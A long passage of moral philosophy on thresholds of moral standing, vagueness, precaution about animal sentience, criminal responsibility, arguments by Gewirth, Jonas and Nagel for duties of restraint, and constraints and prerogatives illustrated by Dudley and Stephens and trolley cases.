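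Even being alive, which looks like a yes-or-no property, requires a decision about what counts as living. Paul Taylor's description of an organism includes reproducing its own kind, which a mule cannot do, though it is plainly alive. It is unclear what principle determines which of the usual functions of living things a being could lack and still count as alive.

Consciousness may be a better candidate. In *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, Ebert (2018) tentatively suggests that the capacity for it is all or nothing and could ground full and equal standing. There may be no halfway point between feeling nothing and feeling something, however faint. Floris and Timmer allow that a sharp beginning is more plausible for consciousness than for autonomy. But Tononi would disagree, since he thinks a light sensor is conscious to a tiny degree. Ebert's suggestion would also give a conscious mouse the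 same standing as a person, which many defenders of human equality would find harder to accept than an arbitrary line.

### A smaller step

Jeff McMahan described the usual threshold as "not so much a line as a chasm" and proposed an intermediate standing for human infants and the higher primates. Ebert argues that this does not solve the problem, and it does seem to replace one arbitrary line with two. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), McMahan later considered a series of increasing degrees of standing between the lower and the higher.

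Floris and Timmer conclude that we cannot do without thresholds, that the thresholds are arbitrary, and that less should therefore depend on them. Suppose the threshold for higher standing is at degree 5 of some property, and one being has the property to degree 4 and another to degree 6. On a view where standing jumps sharply at the threshold, the first might have a standing of 4 and the second a standing of 10, so the second being's interests would count for two and a half times as much. Yet nobody can say why the threshold is at 5 and not at 4, which would have given the first being higher standing too.

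On the *moderate discontinuity view*, which Floris and Timmer defend, crossing the threshold makes only a modest difference. Large differences in standing are possible only between beings far apart on the scale, and that distance mainly explains them. In one version, standing rises steadily up to the threshold and then stays level. The being at 6 and a being at 10 then both have a standing of 5, only slightly more than the being at 4. Other versions add a small jump at the threshold or let standing keep rising above it.

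Speeding fines can work in a similar way. A limit of 30 miles an hour could as easily have been 28 or 32, so it would be harsh to send everyone who drove at 33 to prison. If fines start small and rise with speed, the exact limit matters less.

The view leads to a dilemma. Suppose a dolphin is at 4 on the scale, a three-year-old child is at 6, and an adult is at 10. Many people believe that the child and the adult are equals, and that both matter far more than the dolphin. But the child is close to the dolphin on the scale, so her interests can count for only a little more than the dolphin's. If the adult is her equal, his interests can also count for only a little more than the dolphin's. He could matter far more than the dolphin because he is further from it on the scale, but then he would also matter more than the child.

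Floris and Timmer keep human equality but give up the claim that humans are markedly superior to other animals. They think this would rule out harming dolphins and apes for entertainment or modest medical improvements. They also think protecting the habitats of such animals could sometimes outweigh expanding farming or tourism.

This is a strong argument against anyone who bases human equality on a mental capacity, but its conclusion is narrower than they sometimes suggest, because a mouse, far down the scale, could still count for much less than any person. The equality they preserve may also cover fewer humans than most people want. A newborn would score lower than a dolphin on most mental capacities, so it would fall on the dolphin's side of the line.

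They are also too confident that an arbitrary threshold can mark only a small rise in standing. If there is a fact about where standing rises, the rise could be large even if we cannot justify a particular figure for the threshold. The argument works best if there is no such fact and we are deciding how to treat beings that are close together on the scale. We would then need a reason to treat the dolphin and the child very differently, and a line that could as well have been drawn elsewhere does not give us one.

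### Whether a vague zone has sharp edges

If a colour chart runs gradually from red to yellow, nobody can find the point where the red ends and the doubtful shades begin, but the red end is still red. This suggests that Floris and Timmer are wrong to say that a vague zone with no cut-off points would spread over the whole scale. Mark Sainsbury argued in *Concepts without Boundaries* (1990) that vague words sort things without drawing any boundaries, even around the doubtful cases.

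An ancient puzzle about heaps makes Sainsbury's position harder to hold. If taking away one grain never turned a clear heap of sand into a doubtful one, we could remove the grains one at a time and still have a clear heap when only one was left. So the supposition must be false. In ordinary logic, it follows that some grain does make the difference, and that grain marks a sharp edge. Timothy Williamson accepts this in *Vagueness* (1994) but holds that we cannot know where the edge is. Some philosophers revise the logic instead. Others say it is true that there is an edge somewhere, but not true of any particular grain that the edge is there.

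Floris and Timmer have therefore assumed something that many philosophers of vagueness reject, though those philosophers have to give up something else that seems obvious. This dispute matters little to the moderate discontinuity view. If the edges of the zone are blurred, standing rises steeply instead of jumping. But if a being at 4 clearly has low standing and a being at 6 clearly has high standing, the whole rise still takes place between them, and we would still want to know why standing changes so much over so short a distance.

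### Vagueness and ignorance

A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and looking more closely will not settle the question. A man who never takes off his hat may also have a full head of hair or none at all, but anyone who lifted the hat would know.

If there is a fact about whether a roundworm feels pain and biologists have not yet found it, the roundworm is like a man whose hat hides whether he is bald. A child who is gradually becoming responsible is more like a man with thinning hair, whose head we can see clearly without being able to say whether he is bald. The child's parents may know exactly what she understands and how well she controls herself, and still have no answer to whether that is enough to make her responsible.

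Floris and Timmer suggest that caution or probability could guide us if standing were merely vague, but both methods better suit the case of the man whose hat hides his hair. We can sensibly say there is a one in four chance that he is bald. It would be odd to say this of the other man, because we can see every hair on his head. If a being is truly a borderline case, no fact settles whether it has standing, so giving it partial consideration seems more fitting than either method.

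### Precaution and probability

In *Animal Sentience and the Precautionary Principle* (2017), Jonathan Birch proposed that when an animal's welfare is at serious risk, uncertainty about whether it is sentient is no reason to delay cost-effective protection. He suggested that if there is good experimental evidence of one credible sign of sentience in one species, lawmakers should protect the whole order it belongs to, such as the decapods, which include crabs and lobsters.

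Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018) examines an alternative, which is to weight a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. If that probability is one in five, we give its interests a fifth of the weight they would have if we were sure.

Suppose a fishmonger boils crabs alive, and stunning them first would cost 50p each. If we knew crabs could feel pain, we would think £2 a fair price for sparing each one that much of it, but we put the chance that they can at 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 40p, so stunning is not quite worth the money. Under Birch's test, however, we treat crabs as sentient because experiments have found credible signs of pain in them. We then compare the 50p with the full £2, and conclude that the fishmonger should stun them.

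The two methods can also disagree the other way, with multiplying protecting an animal that Birch's test does not. Suppose the crabs have barnacles on their shells. Nobody has found any sign of sentience in barnacles, but we put the chance at 1 per cent, and boiling would hurt them as much as crabs if they could feel it. The fishmonger could kill them painlessly for 1p each. Birch's test gives the barnacles no protection. Multiplying values sparing each one the pain at 2p, so by that method the fishmonger should pay.

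Multiplying avoids any sudden jump, but it depends on figures that nobody knows how to establish. If we had put the chance for crabs at 30 per cent, stunning would have been worth it. Large numbers are also a problem. If each bacterium had a one-in-a-million chance of being able to suffer as much as a crab, the tens of trillions in the fishmonger's gut would count for as much as tens of millions of crabs that we were sure could suffer. Someone who multiplies can reply that a bacterium would surely suffer far less than a crab, but we would have to guess how much less.

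Birch's test is easier to apply, and Parliament included crabs, lobsters and octopuses in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 after he led a review of the evidence. But the test brings back a threshold, this time for evidence, so one good experiment can gain protection for a whole order of animals. This is less troubling than a jump in moral standing, because lawmakers can openly treat a rule about evidence as a convention and change it if it works badly.

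### The age of criminal responsibility

Courts need an age of criminal responsibility even though philosophers disagree about when a child becomes responsible. In England, a child can be guilty of a crime from the age of ten. In Scotland the age is twelve, raised from eight by a 2019 Act. An eleven-year-old can therefore be prosecuted for burning down a barn outside Carlisle, but not for doing so in Gretna, about ten miles away. In 2019 the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child recommended a minimum age of at least fourteen everywhere, partly because the capacity for abstract reasoning is still developing at twelve and thirteen.

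Crossing the border doesn't change what a child understands, but a legislature can choose a fixed age because it is easy to check and treats children of the same age alike. Floris and Timmer reject this sort of convention as a basis for moral standing. It is more acceptable here because it settles what the state may do to a child while leaving open what the child understood.

English law used to be more flexible. Courts presumed that a child aged ten to thirteen could not commit a crime, but the prosecution could rebut the presumption by proving that the child knew the act was seriously wrong, not just naughty. In 1995 the House of Lords considered the case of a twelve-year-old who had run from the police after he and another boy tampered with a motorcycle. It held that running away did not prove he knew the act was seriously wrong, since children also run away after mere mischief. Parliament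 abolished the presumption in 1998, but a similar one survives in much of Australia.

The presumption worked like a vague zone with sharp edges, as Floris and Timmer would expect. But the edges mattered less than a single threshold would have, because a child who had just turned ten still could not be convicted unless the prosecution could show what he understood. The presumption also reversed Carter's advice, because the court had to examine the understanding of a child in this zone before convicting him, whereas it would normally take a forty-year-old's understanding for granted.

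### Separate lines for standing and duties

The boys in Carlisle and Gretna have had moral standing all their lives, so standing and duties need not begin at the same time. Duties may not all begin at the same time either. A child can owe it to a cat not to hurt it years before she can owe it to anyone to keep a complicated promise. Each duty can begin when she can understand the reason for it and act on that reason.

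Moral standing might also need more than one threshold. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, mentions the possibility that we have one set of duties to living things, another to sentient beings and another to rational ones. Each set would then need its own threshold.

The lowest of these steps may matter less than it seems to, at least if feeling is what grounds standing. A creature that could barely feel would presumably have very faint pains. Even if those pains counted as much as equal pains in anyone else, its claims on us would begin close to zero. A right not to be killed does not weaken gradually in this way, so it is harder to explain why it should begin at any particular point.

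Mistakes about standing and mistakes about responsibility also have different consequences. If we wrongly deny that a crab has standing, we may boil it alive, whereas if we wrongly grant it standing, we have wasted 50p on protecting it. With responsibility, the worse mistake is often to credit a being with too much, because a child who did not understand what he was doing may end up with a criminal record. Someone who is unsure about a being therefore has reason to be generous about its standing and slow to punish it. A person the child has harmed may still be right to want an apology, whether or not the law holds him responsible.

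## Why a being that can be responsible owes others restraint

A child who can see that pulling a cat's tail hurts the cat is able to stop for that reason, but that ability alone doesn't give her a duty to stop, just as being able to whistle doesn't give her a duty to whistle. The ability is still necessary, because people can only have duties to do what they are able to do.

Suppose a builder is about to seal a disused chimney when he hears a jackdaw fluttering inside. If he seals it now, he will get home an hour early and the bird will starve. He understands this, and he could wait for it to climb out. The jackdaw will never return the favour, so a morality based on reciprocity gives him no reason to wait. Anyone who thinks he ought to wait needs a premise that explains why being able to spare the bird obliges him to do so. The philosophers Alan Gewirth, Hans Jonas and Thomas Nagel each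 offered a different one.

### Gewirth's argument from action

Gewirth wanted to convince even people who don't care about morality, such as Carl, who pushed his neighbour down the stairs for £900. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) therefore begins with what Carl must think about his own actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents it in roughly this form:

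1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to interfere with them.
4. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents also have purposes, so I must accept that every agent has the same right.

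"Good" in the first step means only "worth pursuing", as Carl thought the £900 was. Freedom is the ability to control one's actions by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food, as well as the conditions that keep a person able to act, such as not being robbed or lied to.

Carl might try to avoid the fourth step by saying that he has rights because he is clever and his neighbour is not. Gewirth answers that Carl would then have to accept that he would have no rights if he were stupid. But by the third step, he must claim rights for as long as he acts at all. The only reason he can consistently give for having them is that he is an agent, and his neighbour is one too.

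If the argument works, Carl contradicted himself on the stairs by denying his neighbour a right he must claim for himself. Gewirth thinks agents must not only show restraint but also help people who cannot secure their own freedom and well-being, when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves. For example, a passer-by must save a drowning child even if it ruins his clothes.

### From needing something to having a right to it

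Most of the controversy is about the third step. Carl needs other people not to lock him up, but it is unclear why his need would oblige them to do anything. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends the step by supposing that Carl denies he has the right. Carl must then also deny that other people ought to leave his freedom alone, and so accept that they may take it away. But this means accepting that he may go without something he has just said he must have.

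Martin Golding objected that "must" and "may" have different senses here. When Carl says that he must have freedom, he is reporting what he needs, whereas "others may take it" gives them moral permission. Golding also thought that someone like Carl could avoid the contradiction by never talking about rights. Gewirth replied that even Carl has to use the word "ought". If a lorry is heading towards him, he will think he ought to jump out of the way. He must then think that he ought to be free to jump, and therefore that other people ought not to hold him back.

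This reply does not seem to work. A chess player may think she ought to castle without thinking that her opponent ought to let her. Gewirth could say that chess is optional, whereas nobody can act without freedom and well-being. But imagine two shipwrecked sailors swimming towards a plank that will support only one of them. Each needs the plank to survive, and so to act at all, yet each may try to get there first without believing that the other has a duty to turn back. A greater need gives a sailor a stronger reason to swim, but it gives the other sailor a reason to hold back only if the first sailor's needs already count for him.

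*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) translates Gewirth's argument into formal logic and checks its validity with a computer program called Isabelle. The conclusion follows, but only with some added premises that Gewirth had left unstated. One is that whatever is necessarily good for an agent ought to come about if it can. Another is that whatever ought to come about also ought to be possible, which implies that nobody ought to prevent it.

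In their notation, the first of these "oughts" is not tied to any particular person, so the sailors would reject it. Each can agree that having the plank is necessary for *him* without agreeing that he simply ought to have it. The proof is valid, but Carl need not accept one of its premises.

Other critics accept that Carl can claim a right for the sake of his own interests, but deny that he must then respect anyone else's. Bauhn (2024) discusses several of them in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*. James Sterba, for example, thought that generalising Carl's claim shows only that each person ought to protect his *own* freedom and well-being. Christopher McMahon could not see why Carl's reason for making a demand would give anyone else a reason to comply with it.

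Bauhn answers that a prudent person thinks about her whole life. She doesn't know what she will want in twenty years, so she wants to protect the abilities she would need for any purpose. Bauhn concludes that she comes to see herself simply as an agent, and must recognise that all agents have the same rights. It is plausible that prudence leads her to protect her own abilities, but it doesn't follow that she must recognise other agents' rights. Carl may save money because he doesn't know what he will want when he is old, and still take no interest in his neighbour's savings.

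### Jonas and the newborn

Unlike Gewirth, who starts with what an agent needs, Jonas starts with what an agent has power over. His main worry in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) was that modern technology could make the earth uninhabitable. The people who would suffer most have not been born and cannot bargain with us or do anything for us in return, so he wanted an account of duty that did not depend on an exchange.

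Jonas's model was a newborn baby. A baby will die unless somebody looks after it, and Jonas thought that anyone who sees one breathing can tell that they ought to take care of it. "Look and you know," he wrote. The duty is one-way, because the baby owes its parents nothing.

*Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) quotes Jonas's two conditions for such a duty. The being must be vulnerable, and it must be exposed to my power, either by accident or by my own choice, which makes the duty "all the more binding". I must also be able to recognise its need. The builder's case meets all these conditions. His duty would be stronger if he had trapped the jackdaw himself by leaving the chimney uncovered for the week and then coming back to seal it.

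Jonas holds that the powerful answer to the weak. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, describes this as a reversal of the traditional idea of responsibility, in which people answered to something more powerful than themselves, such as God, a ruler or the law.

### Whether Jonas derives an "ought" from an "is"

Jonas seems to argue that because a baby is helpless, someone ought to help it. David Hume's famous objection is that no statement about how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. Gewirth tried to avoid this problem by starting from an agent's own judgements about what is good. Jonas instead denied that the objection is sound.

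Jonas replied that this objection assumes a picture of nature from which philosophers have removed all value. If nothing in the world is good or bad in itself, then no fact about the world can establish what we should do. But this picture is a philosophical theory that science has not proved. He proposed a different picture, in which every organism has purposes of its own. A bacterium that takes in food is working to stay alive, and he thought that in doing so it affirms that its existence is worth having.

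Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, explains how Jonas derives a duty from the capacity to have purposes. Jonas holds that this capacity is good in itself, and that whatever is good in itself ought to exist. This "ought to be" does not yet require anyone to act. But when a being with this capacity comes into the power of someone who can recognise its value, the "ought to be" becomes an "ought to do" for that person.

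Jonas argued that having purposes is good because nobody can consistently deny it. A person who thinks it would be better to be free of all purposes has made that freedom his purpose. But this shows at most that purposes are hard to avoid. Likewise, someone who wants to persuade a noisy room that silence is best has to speak, but that does not make speech good.

Jonas is right that Hume's principle doesn't prove that nature has no value, but he still needs a reason to think it has value. Tiarsmith objects that nature makes good and evil actions equally possible, so it is hard to see how we could learn from it which to choose. A tapeworm strives to stay alive just as its host does, but their striving doesn't show that either ought to succeed.

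Jonas can appeal instead to the newborn. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may look at a baby and feel no responsibility, so the feeling cannot support a universal duty. But these people might be failing to notice a real duty, and Jonas himself allowed that people can be deaf to the baby's claim. Strachan Donnelley, in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, adds that philosophy has to begin with experience, even though experience offers no guarantees. That seems reasonable, but most people are surer that they should help a baby than that purposes are good in themselves. They may be responding to the baby's ability to suffer.

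### Nagel's argument about pain

Nagel began with a question that parents often ask their children: how would you like it if someone did that to you? In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he pointed out that if someone ground his heel into your foot for fun, you would not only dislike it but resent it, and you would think that your pain gave him a reason to stop. But you are only one person among many, all equally real, so if your pain gives him a reason to stop, his pain would also give you a reason to stop hurting him.

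Carl could reply that everyone has a reason to avoid his own pain and nobody has any reason to care about anyone else's. This is consistent as long as he never resents anybody. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel tried to show how strange it would be to believe it. He imagines lying in a hospital after a fire, in terrible pain, while the patient in the next bed says he hopes they will both get morphine. If Carl is right, this remark ought to be baffling, because the other patient has a reason to want morphine for himself but none to want it for Nagel, unless Nagel's groaning annoys him.

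Carl could still be right, but this shows how much he has to believe. He must think that the awfulness of his own agony gives nobody else any reason to help him. Nagel thought that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that it would feel just as bad whoever had it. This premise is much easier to accept than Gewirth's claim about rights or Jonas's claim about purposes.

Nagel's claim is also narrower than Gewirth's premise. Nagel thought that only some of my aims give other people reasons. Anyone has a reason to want my splitting headache to stop, but my longing to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't necessarily give a stranger a reason to want me to reach the top.

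The jackdaw does not need to understand any of this. If it can suffer, its hunger and panic will be bad for it even though it can't think about whose they are. The builder has a reason to wait, and his only reason not to is that waiting would take an hour of his evening. Since the reason to wait is for the bird's own sake, he would wrong the bird by going ahead just to save that hour.

Jonas's account is still useful because Nagel's argument doesn't single out the builder. Everyone has the same reason to want the jackdaw to escape, but the builder has a duty that others lack because he is about to seal the chimney and knows the bird is there. We can accept this part of Jonas's view without accepting his theory of value.

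### Which beings each argument protects

Suppose the builder has an apprentice, and a buddleia is growing out of the brickwork. The table shows whom each argument would protect if its premises are true.

| | Gewirth | Jonas | Nagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The apprentice** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A newborn** | As a future agent | Yes | Yes |
| **The jackdaw** | No | Yes | Yes, if it can suffer |
| **The buddleia** | No | Yes | No |
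| **An unfeeling machine with aims** | Yes, if it is an agent | Only if its aims are its own | No |

Gewirth's argument protects agents because consistency requires Carl to grant rights only to beings that are like him in the relevant way. Gewirth held that being an agent is all or nothing, so a brilliant planner has no greater rights than a muddled one. But he also held that human beings who lack some of an agent's abilities have rights reduced in proportion to what they lack. If some of these abilities bring some of the rights, it is hard to see why a jackdaw that chooses where to nest should have none. More fundamentally, his five steps don't justify partial rights for anyone.

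Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention a proposal by Kornai (2014) to use Gewirth's principle to make highly capable AI systems safe. A machine that recognised both itself and human beings as agents would have to respect our rights or contradict itself. By the same argument, we would have to respect the machine's rights. But a machine that rejected the premise about what ought to come about could harm us without contradicting itself.

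Like Taylor, Jonas thought a machine such as a clock only serves its maker's purposes. But he thought we can have responsibilities towards a court of law, because its judges pursue justice themselves. Whether we could have responsibilities towards a machine would depend on whether it was more like the clock or the judges.

Jonas's argument may protect too many living things. The builder has power over the buddleia and can see that it is alive, so he seems to owe it something too. Jonas accepted that living things have to use one another to survive but, as Tiarsmith points out, never fully explained how to settle their competing claims. He gave priority to the survival of humanity, on the grounds that only human beings can be responsible and that responsible beings must continue to exist. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* argues that Jonas never explains why other animals cannot rise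 above their own interests. The monkeys that went hungry make this objection harder to dismiss.

### Whether more power brings heavier duties

Moser attributes to Jonas the view that the more power someone has, the more responsibility he has towards the weak. But not every duty grows with power. A heavyweight boxer and a frail old man have the same duty not to hit a baby, although the boxer could do much more damage.

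But a more powerful being does have more to be responsible for. A man with a rowing boat and a harpoon could not wipe out a species of whale, so he did not have to consider whether he might. Jonas thought that people acquired responsibility for nature as a whole only when they became able to upset its balance. Power also makes it easier to help. On Gewirth's view, a duty to help lapses if helping would require a sacrifice comparable to what is at stake, so a frail passer-by need not risk his life on the roof to free the jackdaw, while a builder who is already up there does not have that excuse.

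Power creates duties only if the being that holds it can recognise what it could do to others. A toddler may have a kitten at her mercy before she understands that squeezing hurts.

Jonas thought that a powerful agent cannot avoid a duty by remaining ignorant. He held that people who can affect the distant future must first try to find out what their actions will do, and that when forecasts disagree, they should give more weight to the worse one. The same holds on a smaller scale. A builder who knows that jackdaws nest in chimneys should listen for birds before he seals one, and if he doesn't listen, not having heard a bird does not excuse him.

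## When the sacrifice of others is undue

The builder's case is easy because sparing the jackdaw's life would take him only an hour. Often both sides have a lot to lose, and nobody can live without ever leaving someone worse off. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices may ruin the shop next door, and a doctor who sees one patient first keeps another waiting in pain. The duty of restraint must therefore forbid only losses without an adequate justification. The simplest cases to begin with are those where the victims have the same standing as the people who gain.

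Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that a sacrifice is undue when the good it produces does not outweigh the loss, counting everyone's interests equally. On this view Carl acted wrongly, because the broken hip harmed his neighbour far more than the £900 benefited him. But the view also implies that you must kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes this objection, that consequentialism permits too much, from the objection that it demands too much, since it would also require you to give up your own life to save any two strangers.

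### The cabin boy

In July 1884 a storm left four English sailors in an open boat, 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope, with two tins of turnips and no water. They caught a turtle on the fourth day and had finished it by the twelfth. On the eighteenth day Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens suggested killing someone to save the rest. The third man, Brooks, objected, and later refused to draw lots. Nobody consulted Richard Parker, the seventeen-year-old ship's boy. On the twentieth day Dudley, with Stephens's agreement, cut Parker's throat while the boy lay helpless. All three men fed on his body until a ship picked them up four days later.

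In the Queen's Bench Division's *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the men would probably have starved within those four days and that Parker would probably have died before them. The Uehiro Centre adds that Parker was the only one of the four without a family. A consequentialist could say that the killing saved three lives and shortened a fourth by a few days. The judges found Dudley and Stephens guilty of murder anyway, and the Crown commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

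Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked who could be trusted to decide that such a killing was necessary, and whether that person should compare lives by strength, intellect or something else. The people who stood to gain had made the decision, and they had picked the weakest. The Home Secretary had prosecuted for a similar reason, fearing that every captain who ran low on provisions would otherwise feel free to eat his cabin boy.

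A consequentialist can share these worries and support a strict law because people judge their own cases badly, yet still think that this killing did more good than harm. But Coleridge also cited an earlier judge, Lord Hale, who wrote that a man under attack may kill his attacker but "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". This is a constraint, a moral rule against harming someone even when the harm would produce more good overall.

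Most people who accept constraints think consent can lift them, at least for lesser harms. If all four sailors had freely agreed to draw lots, the loser could not have complained that the others took his life without his consent. In 1842 an American court had recommended choosing by lot, which Coleridge thought strange. He may have dismissed the idea too quickly, since an agreed lottery would at least have treated the four as equals.

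The killing also had to be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would have worked. The jury found that the men needed to eat someone, but that there was no greater need to kill Parker than to kill any of the others. If Parker was likely to die first, the men might have waited and killed nobody, though one of them might have died in the meantime.

### Doing harm and allowing it

If the men had let Parker die instead of killing him, few people would have called it murder. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2024) begins her account of the constraint on harming by asking whether killing differs morally from letting die.

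Suppose a lifeboat crew has time for only one trip. Five swimmers are drowning to the south and one to the north. The crew may go south, even though the swimmer to the north will drown. Now suppose that he is floating in the narrow channel that leads south, and the only way to reach the five in time is to run him over. Most people think the crew must not do it, although one person would die and five would live, as in the first case.

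James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, even though he only let the boy die.

He does, but Jones wanted the boy dead and could easily have saved him. The difference may matter only when there is a good reason not to rescue someone, such as five others drowning. The swimmer to the north and the five can all ask the crew for help. The swimmer in the channel is asking only that the crew leave him alone, and he can ask this however many people need the crew's help.

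### Harming someone as a means

The distinction between doing and allowing does not explain why people approve of some killings. In a case Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley, but not that a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients, even though both would be killing one person to save five.

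The usual explanation is that the surgeon uses the visitor as a means, whereas the worker's death is a side effect. We can test for this by imagining that the victim is not there. If the side track were empty, turning the trolley would still save the five, but if there were no visitor, the surgeon would have no organs to transplant. By this test, Dudley used Parker as a means, because he needed the body.

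Armies rely on the same distinction. Edmonds (2025) notes that the US military academy at West Point has taught the trolley problem to future officers for many years. A general who bombs an arms factory may foresee that people living nearby will die, but their deaths do not help him achieve his aim, as they would if he bombed the town to frighten its government into surrender. He must still show that he had no safer way to stop the factory. The harm must also be proportionate, so he may not flatten a district to destroy one lorry.

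T. M. Scanlon has objected that an agent's intentions rarely determine what he may do. Suppose two pilots will fly the same raid on a factory, and one of them secretly hopes that the civilian deaths will break the enemy's morale. His hope is vile, but it would be odd to ground him and let the other pilot drop the same bombs. A defender of the means principle can agree and judge the raid by what would justify it rather than by what each pilot is thinking. Either pilot may fly if destroying the factory is enough to justify the raid, but neither may if its benefits would outweigh its harms only because it spread terror.

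### Kant and the hijacked aircraft

Kant gave the best-known statement of this idea when he said we must never treat a person *merely* as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but the driver has agreed to the journey and has his own reasons for making it. Kant's example of the wrong kind of use is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. The lender cannot agree to his real plan, because it works only if she doesn't know what it is.

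As a rule about attitudes, this forbids too much. Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who thinks of the man selling him coffee as a vending machine, and would rob him if it were worth the trouble. But the gangster does nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. A more plausible rule forbids imposing serious harm on people as a means without their consent. That rule covers Parker, who might have agreed to a lottery but never had the chance.

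Germany's highest court applied Kant's idea to a much harder case. A 2005 law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if hijackers were going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Parliament passed it in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled above Frankfurt's banks in a stolen plane and threatened to crash into one of them.

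The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down hijacked planes, because the constitution did not permit them to use military weapons in such an emergency and because killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their dignity. The hijackers already treat these people as objects, and the state would do the same if it killed them "as a means to save others".

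The judges rejected several arguments for the law. One was that passengers consent to this risk when they board, which the judges called a "preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, but the judges held that the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but the judges held that it may use only means that respect the rights of those on board, whom it must also protect.

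However, the passengers' deaths are not a means in the sense that explains the surgeon's case, because shooting down the aircraft would work just as well with no passengers aboard. The passengers are more like the worker on the side track, except that they have less to lose, since the aircraft is about to crash. Someone who would turn the trolley therefore needs another reason to spare the aircraft.

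Uncertainty is a better argument, and a strong one, against giving ministers such a power in advance. A pilots' association told the court that fighter crews can learn very little about what is happening inside another aircraft, so a minister would have to guess. The man above Frankfurt, who was alone, turned out to be confused and landed without a fight. This argument doesn't show that shooting would be wrong if the minister knew everything, though the judges thought it would still violate the passengers' dignity.

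### Favouring oneself

Constraints answer the complaint that consequentialism permits too much. Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, first published in 1982) responds to the complaint that it demands too much by proposing that people may give their own interests extra weight. People care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and Scheffler thinks morality should allow for this. Simply giving everyone half their time off from morality would not work, because they could spend that time torturing people.

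Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, restates Scheffler's permission using a multiplier, M. A person may do what is better for herself and worse overall as long as

loss to others ≤ M × gain to herself

Suppose M is 10, and a woman would get 3 units of welfare from an evening at a concert. She may go even if staying in to help her neighbour would do him up to 30 units of good. If it would do him 31, she must stay. She may always give her own interests only their ordinary weight, so she may stay and help in either case. If M were 1, she would have to do whatever was best overall, and if M had no limit, she could ignore her neighbour.

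M need not be the same for every loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a person might have to put up with a headache if the benefit to others were five times her loss, but might not have to give up her legs or her life unless the benefit were twenty or thirty times her loss.

Kagan objects that the formula takes no account of who causes the loss. Most of us think that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If the money is worth 1 unit to its owner and the life is worth 1,000 to the stranger, the formula permits keeping the money only if M is at least 1,000. But then it also permits a man to kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, since he too gains 1 while someone else loses 1,000. Similarly, if Carl need not spend £900 to spare a stranger a broken hip, the formula also permits him to push his neighbour down the stairs to gain £900. Consequentialism, by contrast, forbids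 both acts.

To block this result, Scheffler would have to add a constraint against harming others, which he was unwilling to do. He could use a much lower multiplier for losses that a person causes herself, but this would bring back the distinction between doing and allowing harm that constraints depend on. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, finds "a distinct air of paradox" about theories with constraints. They forbid you to kill one person even when the killing would stop two other people from each committing a murder. If murder is so terrible, it is puzzling that we should not try to minimize the number of murders.

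The puzzle is less serious if a constraint protects a claim that one person has against another. Parker had a claim against Dudley that Dudley not kill him. If two murderers had been at work in London that day, their victims would have had equally strong claims, but against the murderers. Dudley might have had a reason to help those victims, yet it is hard to see how their danger could have cancelled his duty to Parker. This explains why someone who accepts constraints would not treat them as a goal of minimizing murders, though it does not prove that there are constraints.

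### Making someone else pay

Thomson eventually changed her mind about the trolley case. *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2023) presents a version that persuaded her, in which a villain ties the bystander to a separate track and gives him a remote control. The bystander can let the trolley hit the five workers, send it towards a single worker on a second track, or send it towards himself.

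Thomson thought it would be admirable of the bystander to turn the trolley onto his own track, but that he did not have to. If he declines, he cannot decently send it towards the single worker, because he would be forcing on that man a sacrifice he was unwilling to make himself. According to an Oxford University Press summary for students, she then applied this to the original case, arguing that if it is wrong to sacrifice the worker when the bystander could have sacrificed himself instead, it should also be wrong when the bystander does not have that option. Roughly, we may not impose on an uninvolved person a sacrifice that we would not be required to make ourselves.

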